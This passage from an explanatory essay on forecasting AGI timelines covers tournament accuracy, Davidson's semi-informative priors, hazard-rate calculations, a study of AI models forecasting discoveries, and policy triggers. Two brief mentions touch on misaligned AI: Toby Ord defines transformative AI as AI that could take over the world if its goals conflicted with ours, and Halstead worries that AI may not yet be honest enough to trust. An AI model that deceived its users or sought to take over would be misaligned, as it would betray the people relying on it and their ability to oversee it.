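The leading models' horizon was about 40 hours, so the most recent growth rate gave the most accurate forecast, although the comparison is rough because METR used new tasks. Greenblatt had reasonably argued for a slower rate because the 2025 speed-up might have been a one-time gain from o3. His argument was about research, and a forecaster who ignored it would have done better in this case.

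The tournament's results are inconclusive. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. But many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and assuming no change would have given a very inaccurate forecast for the MATH benchmark.

#### What benchmarks leave out

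Forecasters who extend past trends probably look better on benchmark questions than they would on other questions about AI, because benchmarks have a past record to extend and developers can train for them. Someone who thinks that AI can't learn on the job, or can't invent important concepts, may agree with everyone else about next year's Cybench score. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups disagreed largely about other things.

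Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as those with late dates predict. This fits the messy experiments that Wiblin describes, in some of which AI managers have run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and still struggle. If the 2025 survey had asked about such work, the people who worried about obstacles might have done better.

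Revenue is evidence against Patel's remark, because customers pay for usefulness and revenue beat the forecasts of a group that was unusually optimistic about AI. But a company can earn a lot by selling a tool that needs supervision, so we can't tell from revenue whether the obstacles to replacing the supervisor remain.

### Which forecasts get checked

The available record of past forecasts is a biased sample, and the bias depends on who collects it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI. Of the five it has settled, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a list of loud ones will mostly contain forecasts that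 expected progress too soon. Todd looked at a broader range of forecasters and found that they mostly expected progress too late.

A forecast marked as missed on such a list may also only have been too early. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which it didn't. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of its code. That figure covers only one company, but the prediction was much closer to the truth than "missed" suggests.

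Formal tournaments are biased in a different way, toward questions that will have clear answers within a few years, so they ask more about benchmark scores and prizes than about whether an AI system could replace a researcher. Accuracy on the first kind of question may not predict accuracy on the second. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks, so the results couldn't show which long-term views to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's views of those risks, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

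Very few forecasts about AGI itself have been settled. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

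A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed when the year ended, but a forecast of 2050 will prove too late only if AGI arrives before then. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have been too early, however well or badly people forecast.

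## Turning research uncertainty into a forecast

Nobody can check most AGI forecasts yet, so people can only judge the reasoning behind them. The hardest part of that reasoning is allowing for ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge and nobody can predict what people will come to know. Someone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper thought the premise about knowledge was "convincing in itself". He was arguing against theories such as Marxism, which claimed to have found laws of historical development.

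Similarly, anyone who could describe in detail how AI models will learn on the job would already have solved the problem.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a discovery by a given date without knowing how it will be made. In 1990 nobody knew how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician could have given sensible odds that someone would prove it by 2000. (Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.) A forecaster only has to describe the result clearly enough to recognise it, such as "a model that learns an office job from a month's experience", and can leave the method open.

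Popper's argument still limits what forecasters can predict. Nobody in 1850 could have given odds on quantum mechanics, because nobody had the concepts to ask the question. A forecaster who doesn't know which steps remain can't add up how long they will take, and has to base the probability on something else, usually how often people have made comparable discoveries.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the chance that the event happens within t years is

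P = 1 − e^(−ht)

With a hazard of 0.15 per year, the chance is 14% within one year, 36% within three and 78% within ten. The average wait is 1/h, or 6.7 years.

A constant hazard means that if researchers have looked for an idea for 20 years without finding it, their chance of finding it next year is the same as it was in the first year. In practice the hazard changes as more people join the search or the tools improve.

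Estimating the hazard is difficult because large discoveries are rare. Someone might count three in AI from 2012 to 2024: AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models. That is about 0.23 a year, but with only three events, a standard 90% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.6. The count also depends on hindsight about which ideas were large. This rate is for any large idea, so the hazard for one particular missing idea must be lower.

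### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the chance of AGI with almost no information about AI. The paper defines AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year how much effort people have put into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

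The simplest forecast uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule starts by treating every possible value of the yearly chance of success as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%.

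Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its very first year. The solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance. In Davidson's preferred version, if that chance is 1/X, the chance after n failed years becomes 1/(X + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

k / (X + n + k − 1)

If X is 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson chose X by considering other technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Values from 100 to 1,000 seemed reasonable to him, and the probability falls from 9% to 1% across that range.

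The formula also shows why decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI is far away. If X is 300, then 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who gave AGI a very low chance in 2021 must therefore have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation by counting growth in researchers' work, and then growth in the compute used for AI:

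| Measure of effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Combining these, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave a central estimate of 8% and a range from 1% to 18%.

Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. They gave lower probabilities for the first few decades of AI research but similar ones for 2036, because they make no assumption about how many of the achievements researchers had completed by 2020. A forecaster who argues that AGI is distant because it requires several achievements therefore also needs evidence that most of them are still missing.

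Davidson argued that trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, and that other ways give similar results. This answers the mathematical objection of a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's work, who later called the approach "useless" because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". It doesn't address the worry that the result depends on the chance of success in the first year, which nobody can measure.

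The 8% was a starting point that deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come. There is now a great deal of such evidence, so using 8% as a forecast of AGI in 2026 would be a mistake. The method remains useful for an idea that nobody has made measurable progress towards.

### Can AI models forecast discoveries?

AI models are trained on more of the scientific literature than any person has read, so they might be able to predict discoveries. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using a set of questions called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, and tested six models on results that appeared after the models' training data ended.

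The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, picked the method that had worked from a list of four 79% of the time. But all six models did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. These questions mixed real advances with altered versions that hadn't happened. For example, researchers found that a certain kind of drug strengthens opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that this finding was unlikely and that researchers would probably find that such drugs don't strengthen the painkillers.

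The models seem to have been better at predicting a discovery's content than whether it would happen, the opposite of what one would expect from Popper's argument. But the models were choosing from a list of four methods that included the right answer. When they had to propose a method themselves, even GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what researchers had done.

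All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. This is partly because Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for advances that had already appeared, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates would look slow. The models were most accurate on AI, perhaps because its trends are more regular than those in biology or chemistry.

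When people and GPT-4o had the same evidence about 100 AI advances, people correctly answered 73% of the questions on whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Some people may have partly remembered the results, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and none of the six models is among today's leaders. On forecasting questions in general, AI agents had matched skilled human forecasters by July. Even so, these results are a good reason not to rely on a model's predicted date for a particular discovery.

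### A worked example

A forecaster who doesn't know whether ideas are missing can make a separate forecast for each possibility and average them. Suppose the question is whether AI will gain some capability within five years. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| What the capability requires | Weight | Chance within five years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 0.4 | 80% | 32 points |
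| One missing idea | 0.4 | 36% | 14.5 points |
| Three missing ideas, found in sequence | 0.2 | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Total | 1 | | 47% |

The hazard for each missing idea is 0.15 a year, and developers need two years of engineering after the last discovery. If one idea is missing, researchers have to find it within three years, which has a 36% chance. If three are missing and each depends on the one before, they have to find all three in that time. The expected number of discoveries in three years is 0.45, and the chance of at least three is

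1 − e^(−0.45) × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45²/2)

or about 1%.

AI systems that do research might raise the hazard. Doubling it to 0.3 raises the chance to 59% if one idea is missing and 6% if three are, which brings the total to 57%. This assumes AI helps with finding major ideas, not only with the routine work around them.

Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. When the weight on known methods changes, the other two weights keep their proportions.

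| Input | Values tried | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on known methods | 0.2 or 0.6 | 36% or 58% |
| Hazard | 0.075 or 0.3 | 40% or 57% |
| Chance that known methods work in time | 60% or 95% | 39% or 53% |
| Years of engineering | 4 or 1 | 38% or 51% |
| Ideas missing in the hardest case | 10 or 2 | 46% or 48% |

Over these ranges, the weight on known methods has the largest effect on the total. Changing the hardest case from two ideas to ten has little effect, because that case adds so little within five years. But the ranking depends on the ranges. If AI could make the hazard ten times higher, the total would be 88%, so people who expect AI to transform research should examine the hazard at least as closely as the weight on known methods.

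The weights should also change as time passes. If five years go by without the capability arriving, the weight on known methods falls from 40% to 15%, because they had an 80% chance of producing it by then. The weight on three missing ideas rises from 20% to 37%.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Learning that an idea is missing is a reason to expect delay, but being unsure whether one is missing can move a forecast either way. Someone who was certain that known methods suffice would lower their forecast from 80% to 47% if they accepted these weights, and someone who was certain that three ideas are missing would raise theirs from 1% to 47%.

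Uncertainty about the hazard can also make both early and late dates more likely. Suppose one idea is missing, and its hazard, instead of being 0.15, is equally likely to be a third of that (0.05) or three times that (0.45). The chance of having the capability within five years rises from 36% to 44%, while the chance of having it within 20 years falls from 93% to 80%. The five-year chance rises only if the hazard could be several times higher than expected. With possible values of 0.05 and 0.25, it would fall slightly, to 33%.

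In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad forecast. Well-informed experts disagree so much, he says, that anyone with a narrow range must assume most of the others are wrong. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median for its arrival was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In July he told Wiblin that he still couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

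A single date can badly misrepresent a broad forecast. Ord's example is an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier. Expert disagreement is a weaker reason for a broad forecast if some experts haven't caught up with new evidence.

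#### Short and long forecasts

Missing ideas matter more the further ahead someone forecasts. The worked example can cover other periods if known methods also have a constant hazard, which would have to be about 0.32 a year to give 80% in five years:

| Period | Known methods | One missing idea | Three missing ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 years | 80% | 36% | 1% | 47% |
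| 10 years | 96% | 70% | 12% | 69% |

A new idea can't affect the one-year forecast, because the engineering alone takes two years. By year ten, known methods will almost certainly have worked if they are ever going to, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about ideas nobody has found yet. Doubling the hazard adds nothing to the one-year forecast, 10 percentage points to the five-year forecast and 15 to the ten-year forecast.

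R1's quick arrival after o1 suggests that two years may be too long for some ideas. So even a one-year forecast can miss an idea that a laboratory has found but not announced.

#### Trends and AGI

A forecast of a measured trend, such as next year's training compute, deserves more confidence than a forecast of AGI. Someone extending a trend only has to judge whether it will continue, and can soon check the answer. Someone forecasting AGI also has to guess how much progress AGI requires and whether any ideas are missing.

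Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that forecasters use in much this way. They give high ratings to trends in compute and investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to scaling laws, and a low rating to specific dates for AGI. The ratings cover how consistent and independent the signals are, so a high rating doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

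### Correcting for what a model leaves out

Every forecasting model omits something, and forecasters often use their judgement to adjust the results. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model, using Brendan Halstead's estimates, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

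Halstead had reasons to expect a later date and reasons to expect an earlier one. AI might become good at coding before it is honest and careful enough for companies to trust, which would slow automation. But Halstead also expected more investment than the model assumed, and early evidence suggested that AI's research taste was already close to that of human experts. Halstead expected the net effect of unforeseen factors to be a delay.

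One way to judge such a correction is to calculate how high the chance that the model is badly wrong must be to justify it. Suppose Halstead's final forecast is an average of the model's forecast and a second forecast for the case where the model is badly wrong, weighted by the probability of each case. Lowering the forecast for an Automated Coder by 2030 from 70% to 60% then requires at least a one-in-seven chance that the model is badly wrong, even if the second forecast is 0%. If that chance is one in five, the second forecast must be 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

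That seems reasonable for such a new kind of model. Until recently, for example, it didn't allow for the time developers need to retrain an AI model after finding a better method. A ten-point correction also matters more for the later date, because it doubles the chance of no Automated Coder by 2035, from about 10% to 20%.

Lifland also moved the model's dates later, partly because of experience with the group's earlier model. That model had given December 2028 for a similar but slightly stronger milestone, while Lifland's own median was 2030. By August, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. Lifland made a smaller correction this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

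Kokotajlo became slightly more confident about the date than the model's output implied, because three ways of estimating it gave nearly the same answer. The three estimates used METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Their agreement is encouraging, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and they share the rest of the model, so an error in the shared part would affect them all.

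Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led the same forecasters to move their dates earlier. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that unknown factors cause delay, though it doesn't prove that the August corrections were mistakes, since a 60% forecast allows for early arrival. A model can omit shortcuts and feedback loops that speed up a project as well as steps that slow it down, and recent AI forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Without evidence that a model errs in one direction, it makes more sense to widen its range on both sides.

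Past errors are the best guide to how much to widen the range. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as their simplest formula predicted, so someone using that formula should make the range about 40% wider. Nobody has a comparable record of errors for AGI forecasts, so the size of a correction is mostly a matter of judgement. Publishing the forecast before and after the correction, as Halstead did, at least lets readers see how much that judgement changed it.

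The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a prediction of when an Automated Coder will actually arrive has to allow separately for regulation or a deliberate slowdown.

### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments and companies to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want them to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way.

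They also recommend deciding in advance which events should lead planners to revise plans that assume AGI is far away, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should take effect when a model shows a dangerous capability, even before its developer releases it. Help for workers can be tied to job losses and wage changes. Sarma and colleagues think support for research should continue whatever dates people forecast, because training researchers and building computing facilities take years.

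They warn against making responses to milestones automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People usually disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

Bengio and colleagues deal with the same uncertainty by describing four scenarios for 2030, which they developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each has a historical parallel:

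| AI progress | Capability in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can't readily learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

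Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't assign probabilities. That avoids false precision, but anyone dividing a budget between them still has to decide how to weight them. Those weights should have changed since the report came out in February 2026. The leading models can now finish about a working week of well-specified tasks, which makes the stalled scenario less likely, although they still need support with messier work.

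Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may not be ready for the harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

#### Will the triggers come too late?

Faster progress makes that dilemma worse. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains the decision to start publishing updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report. Time horizons now grow about tenfold between annual reviews. Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't resolve until transformative AI is already arriving, when only crude responses will be possible.

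Sarma and colleagues' examples may already be close. Going from a working week to several weeks takes only a few doublings. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, though that isn't quite the same as automating it.

One solution is to set triggers earlier. Suppose a government needs 18 months to prepare for AI that can complete well-specified tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon doubles five times in 18 months, so the government would have to start preparing when the horizon reached about 62 hours, or a week and a half of work. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, the government could wait until it reached about two months of work. If progress became twice as fast just after the trigger, the government would have only nine months to prepare.

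Early triggers produce more false alarms, so they suit measures that are cheap or easy to reverse. Slow preparations may have to begin without waiting for a trigger. Sarma and colleagues point out that it takes years to pass laws and build programmes for unemployment insurance and retraining, so a government that waits for mass job losses will be too late to help many of the people affected. They acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, much of what they recommend wouldn't be ready in time.

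A trigger also works only if someone notices that AI has reached it. The share of AI research that AI does may be the most useful warning of rapid progress, but the laboratories hold the best data, and Anthropic kept much of what METR saw out of the published report. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to start measuring this share in a standard way now, so that they can compare the figures and give them to governments or other laboratories if needed.
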